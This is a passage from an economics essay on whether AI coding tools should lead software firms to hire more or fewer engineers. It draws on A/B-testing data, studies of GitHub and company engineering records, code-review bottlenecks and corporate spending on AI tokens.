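This undermines the example firm's orderly list. A company that can't tell its good ideas from its bad ones can't build the best ones first, so the 500th idea it tries should be worth about as much, on average, as the 50th. The curve of expected values is then nearly flat, so η is high and the case for hiring is strong, provided that the average idea is worth more than it costs. Real companies are somewhere in between. They can tell that a major product is worth more than a new button label, but often can't tell which of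 two button labels is better.

Whether the average idea is worth its cost depends on testing. Suppose a good idea brings the example firm $180,000, a useless one brings nothing and a harmful one loses $120,000, and that all three are equally common. If the firm ships everything, the average idea is worth $20,000. If it tests each idea and ships only the good ones, the average idea it builds is worth $60,000. At $50,000 per feature, extra ideas make money on average for the firm that tests and lose money for the firm that ships everything. An output gain of 1.5 cuts the cost to $33,333, but the firm that ships everything would still lose money on the average feature, so using AI to ship more would add to its losses.

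A/B tests succeed less often on products that have already had years of testing. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects published success rates and calculates how many apparent successes would be flukes under standard test settings.

| Where companies ran the tests | Ideas that truly help | Apparent successes that are flukes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
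| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

These figures are rough because the companies count success in different ways. In a 2013 post, Bing attributed its low success rate to being "an optimized domain", where earlier work had already captured many of the gains. This is direct evidence of diminishing returns to features. The remaining ideas get worse as a product matures, even if nobody can rank them.

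Successful features also bring small gains. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a test at Bing rarely moves a measure by more than 0.3 percent. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search over a year and a half together raised the share of visitors who book by 6 percent, and the average successful one contributed 0.3 percent. That fits the 8 percent success rate in the table, which implies 20 successes at 0.3 percent each.

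The 250 ideas tried raised bookings by an average of 0.024 percent each. If sales rise in line with bookings, an average idea brings $240,000 a year to a company with $1 billion in sales and $24,000 a year to one with $100 million. An idea that costs $50,000 pays for itself in the first year at companies with sales above about $208 million, ignoring the cost of serving the extra customers. When AI cuts the cost to $33,333, that threshold falls to about $139 million. The same feature can therefore justify an engineer at a large company and lose money at a small one. The c in the formula for feature value accounts for this difference. The gain from AI is greatest for companies just below the old threshold, where this kind of work becomes worthwhile for the first time.

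### When a few ideas carry most of the value

Averages like Airbnb's hide the occasional idea that is worth far more than the rest. At Bing, the top 2 percent of ideas produced about three-quarters of the gains. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines how this affects the number of ideas a company should try.

In their model, a company has a number of ideas and a fixed number of users on whom to test them. It doesn't know what any idea is worth. It assigns some users to each idea and gets an estimate of the idea's value, which is less noisy when more users take part. After seeing the test results, it ships every idea it expects to do more good than harm. The company has to choose between testing a few ideas thoroughly and many ideas roughly.

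The answer depends on how rare very good ideas are. In many sets of data, the chance that an idea is worth more than some large amount x falls in proportion to x^(−α), where α (alpha) is the tail coefficient. The lower α is, the more of the total value comes from a few exceptional ideas. If a test has few users, the company should ship only ideas whose results stand far above the noise. The noise shrinks with the square root of n, the number of users in the test, and so does the threshold for shipping. Adding up the value of all the ideas above that threshold, Azevedo and colleagues find that a test is worth roughly

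n^((α−1)/2)

multiplied by a constant. When α is above 3, the exponent is above 1, so doubling a small test more than doubles its value, and the company should concentrate its users on a few ideas. When α is below 3, the exponent is below 1. Even a rough test is then enough to spot the exceptional ideas, and the company should try everything it has.

The formula also gives the value of having more ideas. If a company splits the same users evenly among I ideas, each test gets 1/I of them, and the total value is proportional to I × (1/I)^((α−1)/2), or I^((3−α)/2). The table applies this and also gives the share of value that would come from the best 2 percent of ideas if they followed a Pareto distribution, the simplest distribution of this kind.

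| Tail coefficient (α) | Value from the best 2% of ideas | Gain from testing twice as many ideas on the same users |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 68% |
| 2 | 14% | 41% |
| 2.5 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 7% | none |

Azevedo and colleagues estimated a tail coefficient between 1 and 2 for Bing. In their 2018 draft, they calculated that if Bing ran more and smaller tests, its gains would grow almost in proportion to the number of tests, and that it could run 20 percent more tests by no longer screening ideas beforehand. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues note in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019) that fat tails also appear in data from Facebook and eBay.

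On these assumptions the marginal value of an idea falls slowly, and η is 2/(α−1). That is above 1 whenever α is below 3, and above 2 for a product like Bing, so such a company should respond to AI by hiring more than in proportion to its productivity gain. This is the best evidence for hiring in the literature on features, but the model assumes that extra ideas are as good as existing ones, and the falling success rates on mature products suggest that they often aren't. It also assumes that building and testing an idea takes no resources, so only ideas and users are scarce, and engineers who only write code add neither. The estimate also depends on a few extreme results, which faulty experiments can produce too, although the researchers chose their data to limit this.

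Many companies also build software that has no chance of a runaway success. Managers can estimate fairly well in advance the value of a tool that saves 30 clerks an hour a week each, and that value can't exceed what the clerks' time costs. The values of the possible projects then have thin tails, and the projects are easy to rank. The company builds the most useful tools early, and extra ones add little.

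### Not enough users to test on

Engineers can write more features with AI, but AI doesn't give a firm more customers to test them on. By the usual rule, each version in a test needs about 16σ²/δ² users, where σ is the standard deviation of the measure and δ is the smallest change the firm wants to detect. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many users.

An article in a marketing journal reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55 percent, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and Linowski's team calculated that when about 7 percent of visitors click a button, as in that case, detecting a 2 percent improvement in the rate takes more than 516,000 users for each version of the page. The team repeated the change on three large commercial sites with more than seven million users in total. The combined improvement was 0.21 percent, which they couldn't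 distinguish from zero.

With AI, changes of this size take almost no effort to write, but only companies with very large audiences can find out whether they work. If a company runs more tests on the same users, each test also becomes less reliable. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculate that when one idea in ten is good and a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting it, 22 percent of apparent successes are flukes. That share rises to 53 percent when the chance of detection falls to 20 percent. The fat-tailed case is the exception, because even a small test can detect an unusually good idea. Otherwise, a company that doubles its output of features without gaining customers will know less about each one, and the extra features will be worth less than its usual average.

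### Upkeep

After a company ships a feature, engineers also have to fix its bugs, adapt it when other parts of the product change and check that new code doesn't break it. The 2009 Microsoft paper recommends against launching a feature that makes no measurable difference, because each additional deployment has a cost and the new code may have had less testing. Removing a feature can also take a long time. When Office Online replaced its yes/no rating of help pages with a five-star scale, it lost more than 80 percent of the responses, and it took eight months to discover and analyse the problem and replace the new version. Kohavi and his co-authors thought it very unlikely that anybody would notice a 3 percent drop and start a project to remove the feature that caused it.

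Suppose that maintaining a feature takes 5 percent of its original building time each year (an invented figure) and that features last ten years. A feature that costs $50,000 to build then costs another $25,000 to maintain. If AI makes building 1.5 times as fast but doesn't speed up maintenance, the lifetime cost of a feature falls from $75,000 to about $58,300, or 22 percent instead of a third. The effective output gain is 1.29 instead of 1.5. At an η of 2, the firm should then increase its headcount by 29 percent instead of 50 percent, because each extra feature also needs years of maintenance that AI doesn't speed up.

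Maintenance work builds up gradually, so it is easy to overlook. A new firm with 100 engineers and no AI ships 400 features in its first year. In the second year, five engineers maintain those features and the firm ships 380 new ones. If it keeps every feature, it ships about 240 in its eleventh year. If AI speeds up building but not maintenance, the firm ships 600 features in the first year, 555 in the second and about 275 in the eleventh, so its lead in new features over the firm without AI shrinks from 50 percent to 15 percent. By then, 54 of its 100 engineers are maintaining old features. If it had cut its staff to 67 after the first year, it would have struggled to maintain its existing features and still ship many new ones.

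## How gains in writing code shrink before release

An engineer in the example firm works 1,800 hours a year and finishes four features, so each feature takes 450 hours. Suppose she writes code for 150 of those hours and spends the other 300 working out what the feature should do, reviewing colleagues' code, testing and releasing. An AI tool then doubles her coding speed, a coding gain (G) of 2. Each feature now takes 375 hours, so she finishes 4.8 a year, an output gain (A) of only 1.2. Even if the tool wrote code instantly, each feature would still take 300 hours, and A would be 1.5.

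In general, if writing code takes up a share s of the work on a feature,

A = 1 / (1 − s + s/G)

Programmers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. He used the same reasoning to show how little a program gains from extra processors that speed up only part of it. Dubach (2026) applies it to AI coding tools in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

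The law assumes that people can spend the hours they save on whatever work remains, but in a team they often can't. A programmer who finishes early usually can't approve her own code, and the colleague who has to approve it may have no more time than before.

### A model of the stages

Demirer and colleagues divide software production into six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At each stage, people combine the previous stage's output with their own effort, such as checking a pull request before merging it. The elasticity of substitution, σc, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of that effort. When σc is 0, a reviewer who can check ten changes a week approves ten, whether her colleagues send her ten or fifty. When σc is above 1, plentiful code can largely replace her effort.

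Suppose AI multiplies what arrives at a stage by G, while the human effort at that stage stays the same. The stage's output rises by the factor

[θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σc − 1)/σc

The weight θ (theta), between 0 and 1, measures how much the stage's output depends on the input it receives. If θ is 0.5, a one percent increase in code from the starting point raises the stage's output by half a percent.

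With equal weights and a σc of 0.25, ρ is −3. Doubling the code then raises the stage's output by a factor of (0.5/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21. As G grows without limit, the G term shrinks to zero and the factor approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Doubling the code therefore achieves most of the gain possible from writing more code at this stage. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σc.

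| σc | Output gain from twice the code | Output gain from unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | no limit |

When tools double the amount of code, the gain is between 21 and 41 percent in every row, so knowing σc helps a manager little. The elasticity matters far more when tools multiply code by ten or twenty.

The losses also build up from one stage to the next. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to data on autocomplete tools and estimated θ at about 0.75 and σc at about 0.25. With those values, doubling the lines of code raises releases by only about 8 percent, because the gain shrinks at each of the five remaining stages. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. Doubling the number of finished pull requests, which are two stages from release, raises releases by about 25 percent. A tool that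 helps a little with the last stages can therefore do more for a firm than one that writes code very quickly.

AI can help at any stage, either by making a person faster or by doing the work and leaving a person to check it. In the second case, output can't exceed what people have time to check. That limit disappears only if nobody has to check the work.

The formula holds human effort fixed at every later stage. Demirer and colleagues make this assumption because the full problem, in which developers shift their time between stages, has no simple solution. A firm can move people to where work piles up, so its long-run gain should be larger than the formula gives.

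### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

To measure how much the gains shrink before release, Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open-source programmers store their code. They combined public activity with confidential records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to find when each developer first used an AI tool.

Developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the gain. The team therefore matched each adopter with a developer from exactly one year earlier who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the equivalent date. They used the earlier year because anyone coding in 2025 might have been using AI privately. They then compared the two developers' changes in output, relying mostly on weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst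 of experimentation.

The table shows how much output rose at each stage. The "model" column applies the pass-through formula to the autocomplete gain in lines of code.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Synchronous agents, measured | All AI tools together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 290% |
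| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues measured the gains from each generation of AI coding tools separately, on different groups of developers. Added together, the gains were 180 percent in commits, 50 percent in the number of projects a developer worked on and 30 percent in releases. A firm whose engineers already had autocomplete should therefore expect about 20 percent more releases from agents, rather than the full 30 percent.

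The model fits the autocomplete results fairly well, though it has two adjustable parameters and only five results to match. It fits the agent results less well. Assuming that synchronous agents help only with writing code, it predicts about two-thirds less growth in files, commits and pull requests than Demirer and colleagues measured. They infer that agents also help with those later stages.

To check how much of the AI gain comes from developers adopting tools when they are about to be busy, the team ran the same comparison for two coding tools that don't use AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits showed a lasting rise of 23 percent after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so 23 percent is a high estimate of the bias. The lasting rise for synchronous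 agents was 109 percent, so the bias can't explain most of it, but it could matter more for the small gain in releases.

The percentages also give every developer equal weight. With synchronous agents, the least active quarter, who had averaged fewer than one commit every two weeks, more than tripled their commits. The most active quarter, with about 20 a week, gained 62 percent. An employer cares about total output, and its staff probably resemble the most active quarter.

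The 30 percent could instead understate A, because A measures features, not releases. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks may put twice as many features in each one without releasing more often.

The largest gap in coverage is that the developer data come only from public projects. Demirer and colleagues note that they have no data on enterprise software or on programs that companies build for their own use. Most salaried engineers work on private code. Customers and managers have often already asked for the features these engineers build, and a company can require its staff to use them, so a larger share of the gain might reach users. But companies also have approval rules and old systems that hobby projects don't, which could make the losses larger.

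A later version of the paper apparently covers more than 500,000 developers and finds gains of 240 percent in commits, 80 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases. These figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI. If they are right, the gain in commits is a third larger than in the earlier version, while the gain in releases is unchanged.

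The team also found more new software in app stores. Apple's store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. But total use of new software did not rise. In Apple's store, Google's Android store and the Chrome Web Store, the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or users just don't find them.

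Randomised trials avoid the problem that those who choose to adopt AI may differ from those who don't. The best known are by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks in which they were allowed to use AI, although, as Dubach recounts, they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. That result is now out of date because the tools were from early 2025. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI (range: 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits took about 4 percent less (range: 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. These trials measure the time a developer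 spends on each task, so they can't show how many finished tasks reach customers.

### Inside 700 companies

Chen and Stratton studied employers directly, which fills some of the gap in the GitHub data. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, gave them records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records cover code, calendars and Jira, a program where teams list tasks and mark them resolved when the work goes live. Firms bought AI tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that hadn't yet.

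In the August 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's paper, coding agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Resolved tasks and completed projects rose slightly, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the data ruled out a gain in output above 12 percent. To check whether teams were finishing larger tasks, which a count would miss, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

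A resolved task is close to a feature in the example firm, so this is some of the best evidence about A. A 30 percent gain in code led to a gain of at most 12 percent in finished work.

The losses came mainly at review. According to Pipeline Mag, the August version put the increase in review time at 49 percent. Reviewers asked for changes in about 13 percent of pull requests before agents arrived and about 25 percent afterwards, although the average pull request was no larger. This could mean that agents submit worse code than people do, or that firms have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company began requiring a senior colleague to approve AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Only one person could approve changes on that engineer's project, and that person looked at the engineer's work about once a week.

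Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14, 2026. The new sample covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms (Software Architektur im Stream, *Produktivität mit KI*, 2026) and runs to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that agents now raise lines of code by 44 percent, pull requests by 35.7 percent and resolved tasks by 13.7 percent, though Chen and Stratton call the last result borderline. The time from submitting a pull request to approval rises by 56.1 percent, and the number of bug reports per developer doesn't change significantly.

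The new estimate is slightly above the 12 percent that the August version ruled out, so that limit no longer holds. The later data include newer agents, and more of the gain may now be reaching customers. But about two-thirds of the gain in writing code is still lost before the work is finished.

A manager at the example firm who mistook the coding gain of 1.44 for A in the formula for L would want 144 engineers if η is 2 and 83 if η is 0.5. With the correct A of 1.14, the manager would want 114 or 94. An executive who expects a hiring boom or large layoffs because engineers write 44 percent more code is making the same mistake.

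Chen and Stratton also found no effects on employment that they could attribute to AI. For agents, the August estimates rule out falls of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total staff and more than 13.8 percent in its engineers. That is strong evidence against large cuts in the first months after adoption, but it isn't enough to determine η. With an A of 1.12 and an η of 0.5, the best headcount falls by only 5 or 6 percent, which is too small a change to detect in the noisy data on engineers.

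### A company that told its engineers to double their output

One company seems to have done much better. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software business asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from submitting 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many.

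Some of that increase would have happened without AI, or came from changes that affected everybody at the company. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers who weren't using it in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 46 percent. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, and neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. They think these methods underestimate the gain, because it grows as people use the tools more.

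Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers submitted more features and bug fixes, not just more routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while the lightest users gained nothing, but the most productive people may also use AI the most.

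The result looks very different from the one at the Jellyfish firms, mainly because He and colleagues count pull requests, while Chen and Stratton also count finished work. The two studies are fairly close on pull requests alone, with 46 percent at this company and 36 percent in Chen and Stratton's revised paper. He and colleagues had no task-tracker records, so their study doesn't show how many more features the company's customers received. They also state that their checks don't show the value of the added code.

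The company was also unusually well placed to benefit because it put no limit on how much AI its engineers could use. He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an average. AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. The gain was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, in older repositories, which hold most of the code at many large employers.

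The company also changed how it reviewed code, letting software do much of the checking. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. About half still got a human approval with no comment.

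At the Jellyfish firms, reviewers spent longer on each change and the queue grew, whereas at this company the queue mostly kept moving because people checked less. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, which suggests that the looser checks did no obvious damage in the first ten months. But reversals are a crude sign of quality, and problems such as code that nobody understands can take longer to appear.

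### Deciding, verifying and understanding

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI compresses the middle layer, in which engineers turn a decision into code. People still have to decide what to build, verify that it works, and understand the system well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain the bottleneck, and argue that more capable models alone won't remove these tasks.

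Deciding what to build becomes harder as code becomes cheaper to write. Companies used to rank their ideas carefully because engineering time was expensive. Harjot Gill, who runs the code review company CodeRabbit, told Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, that this filter is gone and that review is the only one left. He sells review software, so he has an interest in saying so. If he is right, reviewers now receive ideas that a product manager would once have rejected, and they have to judge whether the code should exist as well as whether it works.

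Understanding code is the hardest task for a firm to hire for. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code carried out 82.8 percent of reviews. He concludes that a firm's review capacity depends on how many of its staff understand each part of its product, and that the firm can't fix a shortage of reviewers by hiring. The programmer Armin Ronacher reaches a similar conclusion in *the final bottleneck*. He argues that if a machine can't be accountable for what it produces, a person has to be, and she can only be accountable for code she understands. Kerner reports that in a survey of 377 engineers and managers by the publication LeadDev, sponsored by CodeRabbit, only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones.

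*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposing view that agents are already taking over the later stages, and argues that they can replace human inspection. It cites SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real problems in open-source projects. An early system based on GPT-4 solved about 1.7 percent of the problems, and by late 2025 the best solved more than 70 percent. This is impressive evidence that agents can fix a defined problem, but weaker evidence that they can do the rest of the work. In SWE-bench, somebody has already described each problem and decided that it was worth fixing, and the project's own tests determine whether the fix works. A company adding a new feature has to decide what to build, describe it and supply the tests itself.

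What companies do in practice supports the opposing view better than the benchmark does. In the LeadDev survey, 47 percent said their organisations rely on agents to review code that agents wrote, though only 14 percent had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing it. The company that He and colleagues studied went further in using agents for review. Demirer and colleagues found that synchronous agents help at more stages than autocomplete does, and they expect the gap between code written and software shipped to narrow as AI takes on later stages.

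By March 2026 nearly 80 percent of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August sample had used AI review tools, but, according to Pipeline Mag, the tools wrote only 23.3 percent of review comments and appeared on 10.8 percent of pull requests. Firms seem to have adopted the tools without yet trusting them with much of the review work.

Verifying looks like the easiest of the three tasks to hand over to AI, because a firm can often write tests and find out whether the AI's checks are as good as an engineer's. Deciding is harder to automate because even experienced people struggle to predict which features customers will like, and only users can settle the question. Whether people must still understand the code depends partly on how serious a mistake would be, since a firm can replace a small internal tool that breaks but a bank can't do that with its payment system.

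In the revised paper, Chen and Stratton simulate software output to 2031. According to Woodruff, output rises by 57.8 percent and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, and rises by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding. In the example firm, an A of 1.58 would mean 80 engineers when η is 0.5 and 158 when η is 2. An A of 4.4 would mean 48 or about 440. Faster review would make it much more important for a firm to judge its demand correctly, because the best headcount at the higher η would be about nine times that at the lower one, compared with about twice if review stays slow.

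### Engineers at the bottleneck

A bottleneck lowers the value of extra code and raises the value of extra help with the next stage. Suppose 50 of the example firm's engineers write code and the other 50 review, test and release it. The two groups have equal weight and σc is 0.25. Before AI, one more person in either group adds about four features a year.

AI then doubles the code that each writer produces. If nobody changes jobs, the firm ships 485 features instead of 400, the 21 percent gain from the stage model. In that model, the contribution of an extra unit of human effort is proportional to the stage's output per unit of effort, raised to the power 1/σc, which is 4 here. Output per reviewer has risen by a factor of 1.21, so an extra reviewer's contribution rises by a factor of 1.21^4, or about 2.15, to 8.6 features a year. By the same calculation, an extra writer adds 1.1 features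 a year, because she produces twice as much code as before but can't get most of it through review.

If η is 1, the next feature is worth about $41,300 once the firm ships 485 of them. An extra reviewer then brings in about $355,000 a year and an extra writer about $44,000, and each costs $200,000. If η is 0.5, the formula for L gives a smaller headcount, but an extra reviewer still brings in about $293,000. The firm can therefore have too many engineers writing code and too few reviewing it.

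The cheapest remedy is to move engineers from writing code to reviewing and releasing it. With 37 engineers writing code and 63 reviewing and releasing it, the firm ships about 541 features, so A rises from 1.21 to 1.35 without hiring. One more engineer in either group then adds 5.4 features. Firms seem to be moving people this way. In Chen and Stratton's revised estimates, as Woodruff reports them, coding labour falls by 22.7 percent and review labour rises by 43.4 percent after a firm adopts agents.

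In an interview with MIT's business school, Demirer similarly suggests that managers make teams smaller and move the people this frees to merging, releasing and maintaining software (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). A company can retrain its own staff for those jobs or recruit new people.

Retraining is easy in the example because any engineer can review any code. At a real company, reviewing code well requires knowledge of the product that a newcomer lacks. If the example firm can hire only people who can write code but not yet review it, each hire adds 1.1 features, worth at most $54,000 a year, and takes up the time of the reviewers who teach her. The firm would turn her down even if its customers wanted many more features, and would rather keep or recruit experienced engineers. A newcomer is worth hiring only if the firm expects her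 to learn the product and stay long enough to repay the cost of her first years.

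## Spending on AI in place of salaries

The example firm has so far paid little or nothing for AI. In practice, vendors usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and an engineer who runs agents all day can use a lot of them. A firm with another $200,000 to spend can hire an engineer or buy more tokens.

Suppose the firm spends $5 million a year on AI alongside its $20 million payroll. AI's share of the cost of a feature, s, is then 0.2. The elasticity of substitution, σp, measures how easily the firm can replace engineers with purchased AI. If AI becomes one percent cheaper and the firm ships the same number of features, it uses σp percent more AI per engineer. When σp is 0, the firm must use a fixed amount of AI per engineer and can't substitute one for the other.

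### Two effects of cheaper AI

A one percent fall in the price of AI cuts the cost of a feature by s percent, so the firm wants s × η percent more features. It also hands some of the engineers' work to AI and needs s × σp percent fewer engineers for each feature. Together, the two effects change the number of engineers it wants by

s × (η − σp) percent

With s at 0.2 and σp at 1.5, a 10 percent fall in the price of AI makes features 2 percent cheaper and reduces the engineers needed per feature by 3 percent. If η is 1, the firm wants 2 percent more features and about 1 percent fewer engineers. If η is 2, it wants 4 percent more features and about 1 percent more engineers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) traces these two effects to a 2018 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who called them the productivity effect and the displacement effect.

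AI becomes cheaper per unit of work when a better model does more at the same price. Besides price, *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists the quality of AI's output, regulation and customers' preferences as factors in a firm's choice between AI and people.

The formula is accurate only for small changes, because a large fall in price also changes s. If the price of AI is multiplied by r, the cost of a feature is multiplied by

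k = [(1 − s) + s × r^(1 − σp)]^(1/(1 − σp))

and the number of engineers by k^(σp − η). The table shows what happens to the firm, starting from 100 engineers and an s of 0.2, when the price halves.

| σp | AI's share of spending afterwards | Engineers wanted if η is 1 | Engineers wanted if η is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 106 | 120 |
| 1.5 | 26% | 92 | 108 |
| 3 | 50% | 63 | 79 |
| 10 | 99% | 1 | 2 |

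At a σp of 10 the demand elasticity hardly matters, since AI does almost all of the work whichever value it takes.

An output gain can also come from the engineers themselves, for instance because they get better at directing agents. A one percent rise in A then changes headcount by

(1 − s) × η + s × σp − 1 percent

The engineers' part of the cost falls by one percent, so a feature becomes 1 − s percent cheaper and the firm wants (1 − s) × η percent more features. Engineers also become cheaper relative to AI, so the firm shifts some work from AI to them, which adds s × σp. Each engineer finishes one percent more, so the firm needs about one percent fewer engineers for the same work, which subtracts 1. When s is 0, the formula becomes η − 1, the result for free AI. When σp is 0, headcount rises only if η is above 1/(1 − s), which is the earlier rule about the engineers' share of the cost.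 With s at 0.2 and σp at 1.5, a 10 percent rise in A adds about 1 percent to headcount if η is 1 and 9 percent if η is 2.

### What firms pay for AI

Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses, publishes figures on its customers' AI spending. Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, reports that the median firm spent $11.38 per employee a month, while the top 1 percent spent about $7,500. In *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz converts these to annual figures of $137 at the median and about $89,000 at the top, and compares them with $224,000, his estimate of the full cost of a senior engineer.

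He calls these amounts spending per engineer, but Ramp divides by all employees. If engineers make up half of a company's staff and do all the spending, the amount per engineer is twice Ramp's figure. But some of the heaviest spenders probably buy AI to run inside products they sell, and that spending doesn't replace salaries.

Taken at face value, the figures imply an s of about 0.28 for the top firms and less than 0.001 for the median firm, whose bill of $137 is too small to have replaced many salaries. With a σp of 1.5, halving the price of AI would change the median firm's headcount by less than one engineer in a thousand.

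Heavy spenders need a large productivity gain to justify their AI bills. If the example firm buys $89,000 of AI for each engineer, an engineer and her tools cost $289,000, and the cost of a feature falls only if A is above 1.45. The 13.7 percent gain in resolved tasks that Chen and Stratton estimated would cover a bill of only about $27,000 per engineer. The top firms may get much more from AI than the average firm in that study, but some may be overspending. On a fixed budget of $20 million, a firm spending $89,000 per engineer on AI could employ 69 engineers instead of 100.

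Some executives set a minimum for AI spending. According to tianpan.co, Nvidia gives its engineers token budgets worth about half their base salary, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 used less than $250,000 of tokens a year. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the idea because it makes the chips that process those tokens. Under the hiring rule, a firm should buy tokens until the next dollar's worth brings in a dollar. That rule doesn't support a fixed ratio of token spending to salary, and a firm where reviewers are already the bottleneck reaches that point early.

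In a survey that EY (2026) published in July, most senior leaders said token costs were making them reconsider their approach to AI. The research firm Gartner expects AI coding costs to pass the average developer's salary by 2028 (Constantin, 2026). Tunguz's three scenarios for 2029 put the annual AI bill of the heavy spenders at 41, 140 and 230 percent of an engineer's cost, a range too wide to be of much use for planning.

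AI bills have grown even though tokens have become much cheaper. Tunguz reports that the input price of GPT-4-level models fell from $30 per million tokens in March 2023 to under $3 by 2026. In the economic model, AI's share of spending rises after a price fall only if σp is above 1, as the table shows. The growth in spending therefore suggests that σp is above 1 at the heavy spenders, though much of the growth could come from firms still learning what the tools can do.

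### From contractors to AI

Ramp's records also show what firms stopped buying. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Ryan Stevens, Ramp's director of applied sciences, tracked what firms paid online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, from late 2021 to late 2025. He chose firms that had paid freelancers through the marketplaces in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

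In the data, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66 percent to 0.14 percent, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

Those trends could have separate causes, so Stevens sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT, expecting the heaviest users to have the most to gain from AI. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had raised AI's share of their spending by 0.8 percentage points more than the lightest users, and had cut the marketplaces' share by 15 points more. He estimates that they spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every dollar they cut from freelancers. The estimate for the next group was $0.30, but it was statistically significant only in the last quarter.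 Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

The three-cent figure is rough. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, and Stevens's own summary, a cost saving of 20 to 25 times, implies four or five. He also leaves out payments to Google and Microsoft, and the cost of engineers who set up and maintain the AI. The comparison probably exaggerates the fall in freelance work. Firms often hire freelancers for a single project, so a firm that spent an unusually large share on them in early 2022 was likely to spend less later even without AI. Stevens acknowledges that the heaviest users were already on a different path before ChatGPT. The comparison also can't distinguish a firm that moved a freelancer onto its own payroll from one that replaced her with a chatbot.

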